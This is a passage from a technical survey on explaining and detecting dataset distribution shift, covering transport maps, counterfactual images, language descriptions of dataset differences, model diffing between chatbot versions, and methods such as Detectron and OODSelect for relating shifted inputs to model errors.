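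where λ sets how much a close match matters. They suggest two kinds of simple map. A *k-sparse* map changes at most k features and leaves the rest alone, which suits a network of sensors when only a few of them have drifted. A *k-cluster* map divides the data into k groups and moves everyone in a group by the same amount, which suits a population whose members reacted differently to the same event.

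To judge a map, they use a score called PercentExplained:

1 − W²(T(p), q) / W²(p, q).

Here W² is the smallest average squared distance that the inputs of one data set must move to turn it into the other. The score is 100% if the moved data match the target data exactly, and 0% if moving them brings them no closer.

A map can score well without describing what happened. In the earlier hospital example, 70% of brightness readings still follow N(0,1) and 30% come from a new machine and follow N(4,1), so the average reading has gone up by 1.2. The map "every film became 1.2 brighter" scores about 52%, but it is wrong about both machines, since readings from the old one have not changed and those from the new one are 4 brighter on average. A more flexible map can score 100% by stretching the old distribution into the new one. It would turn a reading of 0 into 0.57 and a reading of 1.04 into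 4, which wrongly implies that the hospital reserved the new machine for patients whose films were already bright.

*Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift* (Stein, Wu et al., 2023) found a similar problem in real data. It used a k-cluster map to explain the difference between people with low incomes (the source) and people with high incomes (the target) in a well-known set of census-style records. The map scored 87% overall but 73.6% on the women in the two groups, partly because it changed the recorded sex of 24.5% of the low earners. Changing a person's sex is useless as advice on how to earn more, and it is a bad description of how high-earning women differ from low-earning women.

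The maps were also unstable. When Stein and colleagues slightly altered the source data, the new map changed the sex of a further 11.7% of people. A reviewer who ran the analysis on two slightly different extracts of the same records could get two different explanations of the shift.

Their remedy is to choose the map that does best for whichever group it serves worst. In the income example, this raised the women's score from 73.6% to 81.8% and lowered the overall score only from 87% to 86.6%. The explanation became much more sensible with very little loss of fit, which suggests that the overall score hardly distinguishes good explanations from bad ones. But the analyst has to name the groups in advance, which is easy with sex in an income survey and harder with an X-ray archive in which nobody suspects that one department stores its images in reverse.

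### Counterfactual images

A map that moves pixels would be meaningless to a reviewer, so for images Kulinski and Inouye show the map's effect on examples. They train a network to translate source images into the style of the target data, and put each original next to its translation. The reviewer looks across many pairs for what changes and what stays the same. Kulinski and Inouye admit that this may demand more of the reviewer than a simple map does, and they leave human evaluation outside the scope of their paper.

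The translated image is a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what this film would have looked like if it had been taken at the other hospital. It controls for the patient, which a pair of real films can do only if the same person was X-rayed at both hospitals. But it isn't an exemplar, because no X-ray machine took it and the network may have introduced any detail in it.

Stein and colleagues use one model to write a caption for each image, their own method to find which words to add or remove, and an image generator to draw a picture from the edited caption. The edit is easy to read, but it cannot show a change that the captions don't mention, and few captions would note that a film is slightly overexposed.

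A domain classifier can also supply counterfactuals. The analyst looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the classifier assign it to the other data set. Hinder and colleagues note that the search takes a lot of computation, that there are usually several answers, and that the results are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny alterations that make a classifier give the wrong answer. If the classifier identifies a hospital by its image compression, the counterfactual may look identical to the original, and the reviewer would be unable to see the change even though it correctly explains the classifier's answer.

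### Descriptions in words

Research on explaining shifts was still rare, according to *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024). One approach is to have a computer write the explanation as a sentence, such as "more of the cats are outdoors". The sentence states a difference that reviewers would have to find for themselves in a gallery, and anyone can check it on images that weren't used to produce it.

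Zhu, Liang and Zou (2022), in *GSCLIP*, built an early system of this kind. It collects candidate sentences, some from templates filled with known labels and others from GPT-2, an early language model. To score a candidate, it uses CLIP, a network that represents images and sentences as points in the same space:

1. Write the candidate and its negation, such as "a photo of a cat with grass" and "a photo of a cat without grass".
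2. Take the direction in CLIP's space that leads from one sentence to the other.
3. Measure how far each image in the two data sets lies along that direction.
4. Run a t-test on the two lists of numbers, and rank the candidates by p-value.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on 100 pairs of image sets whose labels they knew. Both sets in a pair showed the same main object, for example cats in two settings. The system ranked an average of 66 template sentences, and put a correct one first 30% of the time and in the top five 63% of the time. If each sentence names one label, a random choice would be right about 3% of the time. In a second collection, the sets differed in attributes of the object and there were about 14 sentences to rank. The figures there were 34% and 71%.

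Performance fell when GPT-2 added thousands more candidates. By the same standard, the first sentence was then correct for 28% of pairs in the first collection and 20% in the second, or 39% and 25% if synonyms count. The marking was also generous, because a sentence counted as correct if it contained the label of either data set, even if it didn't identify which of the two it described.

The top-ranked sentence was usually wrong, even when synonyms counted as correct. The t-test does little to filter out wrong sentences, since about 185 of 3,700 candidates would pass at the 5% level even if the two data sets were the same. A reviewer can't tell this from one fluent sentence, but can see that a gallery of examples is ambiguous.

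Later systems give a model samples of the data before it proposes differences. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) uses a proposer, which is a model that can read images, and a ranker. In each of three rounds, the proposer receives 20 new random images from each data set and writes ten possible differences. The ranker then orders the 30 candidates, and the top one becomes the explanation. In another version, the proposer reads captions instead of images, so it misses anything the captions leave out.

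A random sample can miss rare cases. If reversed films make up 1% of the target data, 60 random films have only a 45% chance of including at least one, and the proposer is unlikely to describe a kind of film that is missing from its input. Giving it the films with the highest density ratios would solve that problem, but its sentence might then fit those films perfectly and almost none of the rest. The analyst would therefore need to score the sentence on a random sample before showing it to anyone.

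The scoring step in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) comes close to the sorting test a reviewer should pass. One model reads text samples from two language models and describes the differences in at most 100 words. A second model then receives a single hypothesis and a single new text, without being told which language model produced the text. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the text fits one of the two language models under that hypothesis. If the hypothesis is worthless, the scores will not separate the two models' texts.

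The procedure summarises the separation as an AUC, computes a p-value for each hypothesis, and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false claims among those that pass. This is a much better reason to trust a sentence than that it seems to fit the examples it came from. But a language model does the sorting, and a person given the same sentence might do better or worse.

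### Comparing two sets of transcripts

The same methods can compare an old and a new version of a chatbot, with the old version's answers as source data and the new version's as target data. Some tools describe whole answers, while others work at a finer level. *BehaviorBox* (2025), for instance, finds and labels groups of words in context that one language model predicts better than another.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two tools of the second kind, using 1,000 real user prompts. The first tool has a language model list the differences between two answers to the same prompt, then groups similar differences and summarises each group in a sentence. The second passes all the answers through a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate features. The tool then picks the features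 whose frequency differs most between the two sets of answers and describes them in sentences.

A language model then judged the sentences on 500 new prompts, deciding for each prompt whether one answer showed the described behaviour more strongly, and which one. Kempf and colleagues report each sentence's *frequency*, the share of prompts on which the behaviour distinguishes the two answers, and its *accuracy*, the share of those prompts on which it identifies the right model.

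The study reports accuracy and frequency separately because earlier work had merged them, so a rare but perfectly reliable difference could score the same as a very common one that was barely better than chance. For a model given extra training on risky financial advice, the sentence saying that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts). For a second model, the sentence about factual errors had an accuracy of 72.0% and a frequency of 26.5%. Which example ranks first again depends on the choice between ratio and difference. Harmful advice ranks first by accuracy, but factual errors rank first by the difference in how often the behaviour appears between the models being compared, at about 12 percentage points against 3.4.

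A model that scores 100% on 17 prompts may also have a lower true accuracy. One with a true accuracy of 84% would still get all 17 right about one time in 20.

The two tools did about equally well on accuracy and frequency, but described changes differently. When they compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, the first tool reported that the newer version used tables to organise information, while the second reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. Kempf and colleagues counted and found that the share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Both descriptions would help someone sort new answers, but only the first would tell most readers what had changed. Only the first tool detected that the model trained on risky advice gave far shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens (roughly, word fragments) compared with 496.

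Both tools failed a harder test, in which the second model had learned to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. The tools correctly reported that its answers were shorter and less detailed, but neither detected the assumption. When Kempf and colleagues went back to the data, they found that the model had never stated its assumption and that few of the prompts gave it reason to, so no choice of examples from those answers could have shown a reviewer the difference.

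Comparing two versions of a chatbot is easier in one respect than comparing two hospitals, because both versions can answer the same prompts. Any difference between their answers then comes from the models or from chance. Two hospitals almost never X-ray the same patients, so a tool that compared their X-rays would also describe differences between the patients.

### Do criticisms help people?

Prototypes and criticisms were designed for human readers, and two studies have tested them on people. Both used the sorting half of the test. Participants saw a few images from each of six groups and had to say which group a new image belonged to.

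The first is the pilot study for MMD-critic. The paper, as Jitkrittum's slides reproduce it, has four participants answering 21 questions each, of which three were for practice. Kim and colleagues' own slides give the number of participants as three. Each person worked under four conditions:

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
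| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random images | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

Four people with 18 scored questions each give 72 answers, or about 18 per condition. The advantage of adding criticisms is therefore only about two answers, and people took about a third longer to answer with them. The larger gap between chosen and random images is more encouraging, but it comes from the same four people. Kim and colleagues call the study preliminary and say they intend to run a larger one.

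The pilot also had no condition that combined prototypes with randomly chosen criticisms, and one of the paper's referees pointed out that participants might have done just as well with those. So the pilot cannot show that the witness function picks useful criticisms, even if criticisms of some sort do help.

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, ran a larger study with paid online workers and kept 1,600 answers across seven conditions. They compared three ways of choosing the images. The first was MMD-critic. The second used the classifier's confidence, with prototypes above 0.9 and criticisms below 0.1. The third, their own, counted the small steps of misleading noise needed to change the classifier's answer. Images were prototypes if the answer was unchanged after ten steps, and criticisms if it changed after one. Workers saw either six prototypes per class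 or three prototypes and three criticisms.

| Method | Six prototypes | Three prototypes, three criticisms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading noise | 55.02% | 57.06% | +2.04 |
| MMD-critic | 53.18% | 50.64% | −2.54 |
| Classifier confidence | 52.44% | 49.36% | −3.08 |

Six random images per class gave 49.80%. Guessing would give 16.7%.

Stock and Cisse's own figures contradict their conclusion that adding criticisms "always helps" people grasp a class. Scores fell with two of the three methods, including MMD-critic, which was designed to choose criticisms. With criticisms added, MMD-critic scored less than one point higher than random images.

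But the figures don't show that criticisms do harm, either. With about 230 answers per condition, the standard error is a little over 3 points for each percentage and about 4.6 points for the difference between two percentages. All three effects of adding criticisms are well within that. Even the best condition beat random images by only 7.3 points, which could plausibly be chance. To detect a true difference of 2.5 points reliably, the study would have needed over 6,000 answers per condition.

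The comparison is also narrower than the question a reviewer would ask. Criticisms replaced half of the prototypes, so the study measured whether criticisms help more than extra prototypes, not whether adding them to a given set of prototypes helps. In both studies the groups were separate categories, such as breeds or species, whereas source and target data usually overlap. For example, most films from a new hospital could have come from the old one.

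## Whether the most shifted inputs show where the model fails

Rabanser and colleagues also use the exemplars to judge whether a shift is harmful. Measuring the model's accuracy on the target data directly requires correct labels, so a hospital with thousands of new films would have to pay radiologists to read them. Checking only the films that look most shifted would be much cheaper.

### A shortcut for judging harm

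The heuristic has four steps:

1. Rank the target inputs with a domain classifier.
2. Have an expert label the inputs at the top.
3. Run the model on those inputs and compare its answers with the expert's.
4. If the accuracy is below a threshold that the user has chosen, treat the shift as harmful.

Rabanser and colleagues report that this separated harmful shifts from harmless ones in their experiments. The slanted sixes in MNIST, for example, came out as harmless. They acknowledge that requiring an expert who can label any input is demanding, but add that a good approximation of the target accuracy took "two to three orders of magnitude fewer labeled examples" than the whole sample contained. Their largest target samples had 10,000 images, so this would mean 10 to 100 labels.

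Random sampling offers the same saving. If a model's accuracy is 90%, an estimate from 100 randomly chosen images has a standard error of 3 percentage points, even when the images are drawn from a batch of a million. To justify the ranking, one would have to show that the top-ranked images give a better estimate than the same number of random ones.

The setting also favoured the claim, which rests on shifts that the researchers simulated in digits and small photographs. They mostly altered 10%, 50% or all of the target images, for instance by rotating them or adding noise. If every image is rotated, the top-ranked images are much like the rest, so almost any choice of images will give about the right accuracy.

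### What the heuristic assumes

To work as a measure of harm, the heuristic needs three things to be true:

- The shift changes the inputs, so that a ranking of inputs can find it.
- The model is wrong more often on inputs with high shift scores.
- Its accuracy on those inputs is close to its accuracy on the target data as a whole.

If the top-ranked inputs are harder than the rest of the target data, the model's accuracy on them is lower than its accuracy on the target data as a whole. Accuracy on the top-ranked inputs therefore correctly estimates overall target accuracy only if the rest of the target data are about as hard.

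Suppose a model gets 99% of ordinary digits right and 60% of rotated ones, and a good domain classifier ranks the rotated digits first. Accuracy at the top of the ranking is then 60%, however many digits are rotated. But accuracy on the target data is 60% if all of them are rotated, 79.5% if half are, and 95.1% if a tenth are. The heuristic therefore gives the same result whether the model loses 39 points of accuracy on the target data or 3.9.

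In the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019), one referee asked for a discussion of the "underlying implicit assumptions" and the failure cases. The researchers replied that their big assumption was that obviously shifted inputs are more likely to be misclassified, and conceded that it "might not hold". They said they would work on measuring how the domain classifier's confidence correlates with errors in real data, and on finding out when the assumption is reasonable. The published paper does not discuss the assumption.

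The same referee objected to a sentence in the submitted version that presented the domain classifier's accuracy as a worst-case bound on the model's accuracy. The published version rightly omits it, because a domain classifier that is right 99% of the time guarantees nothing about the model's accuracy. Another referee, according to NeurIPS, thought the parts on characterising shifts and judging their harm were the most significant in the paper but had too little support to be usable.

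### Plainly shifted but harmless

Rabanser and colleagues' best example of a harmless shift is COIL-100, a collection of images of 100 objects that they split by camera angle. Every target image shows a side of the object that the source images don't, yet the classifier stayed as accurate as before, probably because many household objects look much the same from behind as from the front.

The heuristic still works in this case if an expert labels the top-ranked images, because the classifier would get them right and the analyst would correctly conclude that the shift was harmless. Without the labels, a reviewer who saw only a page of unfamiliar views might easily assume that the model would fail on them.

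Harmless shifts are also common in tables of real records. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, including Rabanser, examined 14 shifts using models for tabular data (*When to Trust a PFN*, 2026). Seven of the data sets were originally tables, and for the others a second network turned images or text into lists of numbers. The researchers counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, and seven of the 14 shifts met that definition. In a set of income records, accuracy rose by 9.4 points.

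An MMD test and a test based on distances to the nearest neighbours nevertheless both raised an alarm in every trial on the income records, and on four of the other six benign shifts. They detected the harmful shifts well largely because they raised an alarm about nearly everything. The researchers' own monitor builds on the idea, developed in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), that good models tend to disagree about the inputs in a harmful shift. It never raised an alarm on the income records, but gave false alarms in at least 92% of trials on two other benign shifts.

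All of these alarms apply to whole batches, so they don't show which inputs the model got wrong. But one of the paper's artificial examples suggests why a large shift can be harmless. In it, a straight line separates two classes of points in a plane. Sliding all the points parallel to the line can move them any distance from the source data while keeping each one on the same side of the line and at the same distance from it, so a classifier that has learned the line makes no new mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues found that even their own monitor raised alarms when the slide was large.

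### Harm that the top of the ranking misses

The opposite failure is worse for patients. A pure concept shift changes the correct answers but not the inputs, so Rabanser and colleagues' procedure would normally produce no list of shifted inputs. Yet if there were two possible answers and the correct one had switched in every case, the model's accuracy could fall from 99% to 1%.

A shift that changes both the inputs and the definition of the label can be more misleading than one that changes only the definition, because it produces a list of shifted inputs to examine. Suppose a hospital starts to store some films with light and dark reversed and, in the same month, adopts a looser definition of pneumonia. The reversed films rank as the most shifted. If the model reads them well, the analyst concludes that the shift is harmless, even though the model now gets borderline cases wrong on reversed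 and ordinary films alike.

Label shift can mislead in the same direction. When pneumonia becomes more common, textbook cases go to the top of the ranking. If a model misses 20% of pneumonias and wrongly flags 5% of healthy films, the rise in pneumonia from 1.2% to 34.2% of films nearly doubles its overall error rate, from 5.2% to 10.1%. But the model might get all the textbook cases right, and an analyst who labelled only those would report no harm.

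The heuristic works better if the model is bad at the whole class, including its clearest members. So whether it reveals the problem depends on where in the class the model makes mistakes, which is what the analyst was trying to find out.

### Which inputs account for the extra errors

For covariate shift there is an exact rule. Let e(x) be the probability that the model is wrong on input x. Its error rate on the source data is the sum of p(x)e(x) over all inputs. If p(y|x) stays fixed, the right answers haven't changed and neither has the model, so e(x) is the same in the target data, where the error rate is the sum of q(x)e(x). Subtracting one from the other gives

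change in error = Σₓ [q(x) − p(x)] e(x).

For images, an integral replaces the sum. The amount each kind of input adds to the error rate is the increase in its share multiplied by how often the model gets it wrong. This amount depends on the difference between the two densities, not their ratio.

Invented error rates for the three kinds of film in the earlier table show how much this matters:

| Kind of film | Change in share, q − p | Error rate | Effect on overall error |
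|---|---|---|---|
| A: upright | −0.1100 | 5% | −0.55 points |
| B: bedside | +0.1001 | 20% | +2.00 points |
| C: reversed | +0.0099 | 30% | +0.30 points |
| All films | 0 | | +1.75 points |

In a batch of 10,000 target films, the 100 reversed films would have the 100 highest density ratios. The model's accuracy is 70% on those films and 87% on the target data as a whole, down from 89% on the source data. An analyst who used the 70% as an estimate of target accuracy would overstate the loss about elevenfold. She would also blame the wrong films, because bedside films add 2.0 points of error and reversed films add only 0.3.

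Suppose instead that the model reads reversed films perfectly. Accuracy at the top of the ranking is now 100%, so the shift looks harmless rather than severe. But the overall error rate still rises by 1.45 points, almost as much as before, because the model's performance on the bedside films hasn't changed.

The rule can also be written with the density ratio r(x) = q(x)/p(x), as long as no ratio is infinite. The change in error is then the average of [r(x) − 1]e(x) over the source data. Since r averages 1 there, this is the covariance of the density ratio and the error rate. So a covariate shift raises the error exactly when the model tends to do worse on the inputs that have become more common. This is similar to the assumption that Rabanser and colleagues conceded might fail, but it applies to all the data and gives common inputs more weight than rare ones. The hundred top-ranked inputs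 may show a quite different pattern.

An analyst can use this form to estimate the harm without new labels, because the source data already have labels. The analyst weights the model's error on each source input by that input's density ratio. The method fails for inputs that the source data lack, and it depends on large ratios, which are the hardest to estimate.

Nguyen and colleagues prove a version of the rule for inputs that each have one right answer, so e(x) is either 0 or 1. The change in error then equals the change in the share of inputs in the model's "mistake region", where e(x) is 1. They conclude that no monitor that responds to changes anywhere in the data can track harm perfectly, because many changes happen outside that region.

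If the right answers change too, the rule gains a second term, the sum of q(x)[e′(x) − e(x)], where e′(x) is the new error rate on x. In a pure concept shift, this term is the entire change in error, and a shift score contains no information about it.

### What fifty labels can establish

Suppose the analyst can label only 50 films and chooses them all from the reversed ones. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 points, so the measured accuracy would probably lie between 57% and 83%. The true accuracy on the target data, 87%, is outside that range. Labelling all 100 reversed films would narrow the range, but the result would still estimate accuracy on reversed films rather than on the target data as a whole.

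Fifty films chosen at random from the new hospital would give an accuracy estimate centred on 87%, with a standard error of 4.7 points, which is far too large to distinguish 87% from 89%. Even if the analyst knew the source accuracy exactly, she would need to label about 2,100 randomly chosen films to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point drop with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Labelling randomly chosen inputs is better suited to detecting large increases in error. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a method that tracks the model's error on target data and compares a lower confidence bound on that error with an upper bound on the source error. In one simulation, the source points covered a third of a circle and the target points covered all of it. The method detected the harmful shift after only a few target points.

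The heuristic is still useful for finding problems with a new kind of input, though it is a bad way to measure how much accuracy has fallen. Fifty random films would probably not include a single reversed one, whereas the films at the top of the ranking are all reversed. If the model gets 30% of them wrong, the analyst has found a weakness that could matter a great deal to those patients, or to all patients if the hospital later stores every film that way.

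An analyst who wants to do both can divide the ranking into bands, label a random sample of inputs from each, and average the bands' accuracies, weighting each by the band's share of the target data. This estimates accuracy on all the target data while still checking the top band separately.

### How error varies with anomaly scores

Whether a model makes more errors on high-scoring inputs has to be measured. In *MedShift*, Guo, Gichoya and colleagues (2021) trained a network on bone X-rays from Emory University to recognise which of seven body parts an image shows. They then ran it on 21,471 images from Stanford. To score those images, they trained an anomaly detector on Emory's images of each body part. The detector gives a high score to an image that it reconstructs badly or that looks unlike its training images.

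They split the Stanford images of each body part into five groups by score, and dropped the most anomalous groups one by one. Accuracy rose from 60.4% on all the images to 66.5%, 70.1%, 72.4% and finally 73.2%. One can work backwards from these figures to the accuracy in each group, and the groups happen to be nearly equal in size:

| Stanford images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Least anomalous fifth | 73% |
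| Second fifth | 72% |
| Middle fifth | 66% |
| Fourth fifth | 56% |
| Most anomalous fifth | 36% |

This relation is strong, and the mix of body parts can't explain it, because each group contains almost the same mix. But accuracy on the most anomalous fifth was 36%, a poor estimate of the 60% accuracy on the Stanford data as a whole, and that fifth contains only about a third of the errors. Even on the least anomalous fifth, the network did far worse than on Emory's own test images, where its accuracy was 91.5%.

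About 12.5 of the 31 points of accuracy lost come from label shift, in this case a change in the mix of body parts. Fingers made up about 3% of Emory's images and 17% of Stanford's, and the network recognised only 7% of the fingers in Emory's test set. If the network had been as accurate on each body part as it was at Emory, the Stanford mix alone would have lowered its accuracy to 79%. An anomaly detector trained only on fingers should not give an ordinary finger a high score, however common fingers become.

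The relation between anomaly score and accuracy differed by body part. For shoulders, errors did not rise steadily with the score. Accuracy was 73% in the least anomalous group, between 84% and 87% in the next three, and 42% in the most anomalous one.

It also nearly disappeared when Guo and colleagues used another anomaly detector. Dropping four of the five groups then raised the average accuracy over the seven body parts only from 55.6% to 57.3%, and overall accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.7%. The groups were now very uneven, and dropping four of them removed most of the wrists, which the network nearly always recognised.

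The stronger result also calls for caution because the shift score relied on the true labels. Each image went to the detector for its true body part, so a high score for a hand meant that it looked unlike Emory's hands. The network had to recognise hands, and it is hardly surprising that it struggled with ones that looked unfamiliar. A shift score that doesn't use the true labels might predict the errors less well.

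### Choosing the score to fit the task

More recent results also depend heavily on the choice of score. In *CaliPPer*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied ten models that predict whether an immune receptor will bind to a target, such as a fragment of a virus. They measured each test case's distance from the training data and compared it with the models' average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks true binders above non-binders. Average precision fell with distance for all ten models, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.92 in absolute value.

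Zheng and colleagues designed the distance behind those figures for this purpose. It combines three parts of the molecules and gives most weight to the parts where small differences signal something new. When they used a simpler distance, the average number of single-letter edits between one part of the receptor and its counterparts in the training data, the average correlation for T-cell receptors fell from 0.87 to 0.43. In an earlier benchmark that they cite, the correlation between average edit distance and performance was below 0.1. An analyst who used a generic score could therefore have concluded that distance was almost unrelated to error.

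The correlations also describe groups of cases rather than single predictions. If the error rate in ten groups rose in a straight line from 10% to 14%, the correlation across groups would be perfect, yet 86% of the predictions in the most distant group would be right. The correlations depend on the performance measure too. For the models of antibody-type receptors, the average correlations were only 0.28 to 0.58 in size when the researchers used AUC instead of average precision. The researchers attribute this to how little the AUC varied.

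The same study shows where reweighting by the density ratio goes wrong. New targets often have sequences unlike any in the training data, and they may also follow different binding rules. A method that relied on density ratios predicted AUCs that spanned 0.13, while the true AUCs spanned 0.37. It was least accurate on the new targets, where researchers most need a warning.

In materials science, *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that prediction errors grew and uncertainty estimates got worse as the data became less similar to the training data. That supports the general idea that models do worse on unfamiliar inputs. But all three studies used outlier scores rather than shift scores, and the bedside films would have low outlier scores because they already made up 40% of the source data.

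### Novelty and uncertainty as guides to errors

Software testers face a similar problem when they have many unlabelled inputs and want to find a model's failures quickly. *TopoMap* (2025) explains that one family of methods relies on the intuition that more "surprising" inputs are more likely to trigger failures. An input is surprising if the network's internal activity on it differs from its activity on the training data.

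Another approach ranks inputs by the model's uncertainty. One such score, DeepGini, is 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i. With two classes, the score is 0.5 when the model gives them equal probability and about 0.02 when it gives one of them 99%.

Uncertainty has generally predicted misclassifications better than novelty has. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019) found that selecting inputs by uncertainty was more effective at triggering misclassifications than selecting them for diversity. In a replication study, *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022), the uncertainty score DeepGini outperformed the surprise methods. A simpler score, based only on the probability of the model's chosen class, did about as well. Novelty may still help when combined with uncertainty, and *When Ambiguity Meets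 Atypicality* (2026) ranks inputs by both.

The rule for the change in error helps to explain this. Uncertainty is meant to estimate e(x), the chance that the model is wrong on x, while a shift score estimates how much more common x has become. An estimate of e(x) is enough to find errors, but finding the errors that the shift has *added* takes both estimates, because an uncertain input may be of a kind that the model has always tended to get wrong and that is no more common than before.

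The same distinction appears in research on detecting out-of-distribution inputs. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), recent studies show that methods designed to detect such inputs are generally poor at detecting the model's failures. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that researchers usually evaluate the two tasks separately, and argues for judging a system on both together because a deployed classifier receives both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

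*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many detectors measure whether an input produces unusual features or an unconfident prediction in the classifier, which doesn't establish whether the input comes from another distribution. If the score from such a detector correlates with errors, the reason may be that unconfident predictions are often wrong, whether or not the data have shifted. A domain classifier doesn't use the model's confidence, so it may not predict errors as well.

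Some errors occur on familiar inputs. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector in a self-driving car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the car was designed for, and a rare European sign may have too few training images for the model to learn it. But the model may also fail to learn a sign that its training data cover well, because the developers chose the settings that gave the best overall score. Unless that sign becomes more common on the road, its shift score will not be unusually high, even if the model often misreads it.

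## Choosing examples by the model's errors

A shift score doesn't depend on the model, so a reviewer who wants to see failures needs exemplars chosen using both the model and the data. Several methods can help, and they differ in what they require and in how to interpret their exemplars.

| Basis for the choice | Target labels | Extra models to train | What an exemplar means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models contradict the model | None | Up to 5, plus up to 500 for comparison | The source data leave its answer open |
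| Better models do worse | For every target input | 710 to 4,200 | It belongs to a set on which gains on the source data become losses |
| The model is confident but wrong | For every input searched | None | A severe mistake, or a wrong label |
| It resembles the model's other errors | For a sample | One simple classifier per class | It fits a pattern in the errors |
| A rule defines a region of the data | None | At most a small decision tree | The region, not an input, is the explanation |

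### Disagreement without target labels

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan developed a test called Detectron in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. It relies on the fact that many different models can fit the same source data equally well. Such models mostly agree on inputs like the source data, but they can disagree on unfamiliar inputs, where the source data may not determine the answer. If an analyst can train a model that does as well as the original on source data but contradicts it on many target inputs, the source data give little reason to trust the original's answers on those inputs.

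The test works as follows:

1. Take the original model, its labelled training data and n unlabelled target inputs.
2. Train a new model of the same type, rewarding it for right answers on the training data and for contradicting the original on the target inputs. Each contradiction earns 1/(n + 1) as much as a right answer, so even n contradictions are worth less than one right answer.
3. Set aside the target inputs on which the new model contradicts the original, and train another model to contradict the original on the rest. Stop after five models, or when no inputs remain.
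4. Compute the share of target inputs on which at least one new model contradicted the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a hundred times with n unseen source inputs in place of the target inputs. Report a harmful shift if the target share is higher than 95% of these results.

With two classes, contradicting the original just means giving the other answer. With N classes, the training penalty on a target input x is

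−(1/(N − 1)) Σ_{c≠f(x)} log g_c(x),

where f(x) is the original's answer and g_c(x) is the new model's probability for class c. The penalty is smallest when the new model spreads its probability evenly over every class except f(x).

A second version of the test uses entropy instead of counting contradictions. For each input, it averages the probabilities from all the models and measures how evenly that average is spread over the classes (its entropy). It then compares the entropies of the target inputs with those of the source inputs.

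Ginsberg and colleagues tried both versions on three shifts: a newer collection of small photographs, tissue slides from other hospitals, and heart-disease records from other health systems. The table gives the percentage of 100 random target samples in which each test detected the shift, for samples of 10, 20 and 50 inputs.

| Test | Photographs | Tissue slides | Heart records |
|---|---|---|---|
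| Detectron, contradictions | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 | 24 / 57 / 82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 35 / 56 / 92 | 97 / 100 / 100 | 45 / 88 / 100 |
| Domain classifier | 3 / 4 / 4 | 11 / 59 / 59 | 15 / 51 / 98 |
| Original classifier's outputs | 7 / 5 / 12 | 16 / 38 / 87 | 13 / 22 / 46 |

These results are remarkable for such small samples, especially on the tissue slides, where the best rival test detected 42% of the shifts with 10 inputs. But training models to disagree doesn't always help much. On the photographs, an ensemble of ordinary models detected 33% of the shifts with 10 inputs, nearly as many as Detectron. A later paper, *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025), describes Detectron as the strongest method for samples of fewer than 100, but on the heart records the domain classifier had caught up with it by 40 inputs.

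The classifiers lost a good deal of accuracy under all three shifts, and the 5% false alarm rate applies only to samples with no shift, so the rates don't show that Detectron can distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues' related monitor sometimes failed to do this. Without target labels, the test can't detect a pure concept shift.

Ginsberg and colleagues use the contradicted inputs to compute a test statistic, but those inputs might also serve as examples. In an experiment with samples of 50 photographs, they trained ten models in sequence and removed the contradicted inputs after each one. The original model's accuracy on the remaining photographs rose as they did this, so the new models tended to contradict it first where it was wrong. An analyst could therefore list likely errors before paying for any labels.

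But accuracy rose in the same way on unshifted photographs, so a contradicted input is doubtful but not necessarily shifted. The list also depends on when training stops. The gap between target and source disagreement peaked after about 50 training batches, and with much longer training the new models contradicted the original on nearly everything. To judge whether the target list contains anything new, a reviewer would also need to see the contradicted source inputs.

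### Inputs on which better models do worse

A single model's error doesn't show whether the input is hard for every model or misleads the best ones in particular. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates these cases by comparing hundreds or thousands of models.

Researchers have often found that models with higher accuracy on source data also have higher accuracy on target data. Many take this pattern, called "accuracy on the line", to mean that spurious correlations are rare in practice. Here, a spurious correlation is one that raises accuracy on the source data and lowers it on the target data. For example, a network might learn to recognise animals partly by the background at familiar camera sites, which would raise its accuracy at those sites and lower it at a new one.

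Salaudeen and colleagues suspected that there were exceptions that couldn't be seen in the average over the target data. Their method, OODSelect, starts with many varied models trained on the same source data. It records each model's source accuracy and which labelled target inputs the model gets right. It then looks for a subset of S target inputs on which models with higher source accuracy tend to be less accurate.

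There are far too many subsets to try, so the method gives each target input j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

corr(source accuracy, accuracy on the weighted inputs) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)².

The first term is the correlation across models, after a transformation that stretches out differences between accuracies near 0% or 100%. The second term keeps the total weight close to S. The researchers measured the final correlation on models they had not used to choose the subset.

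The table gives the largest subset they found for each data set with a correlation below −0.3.

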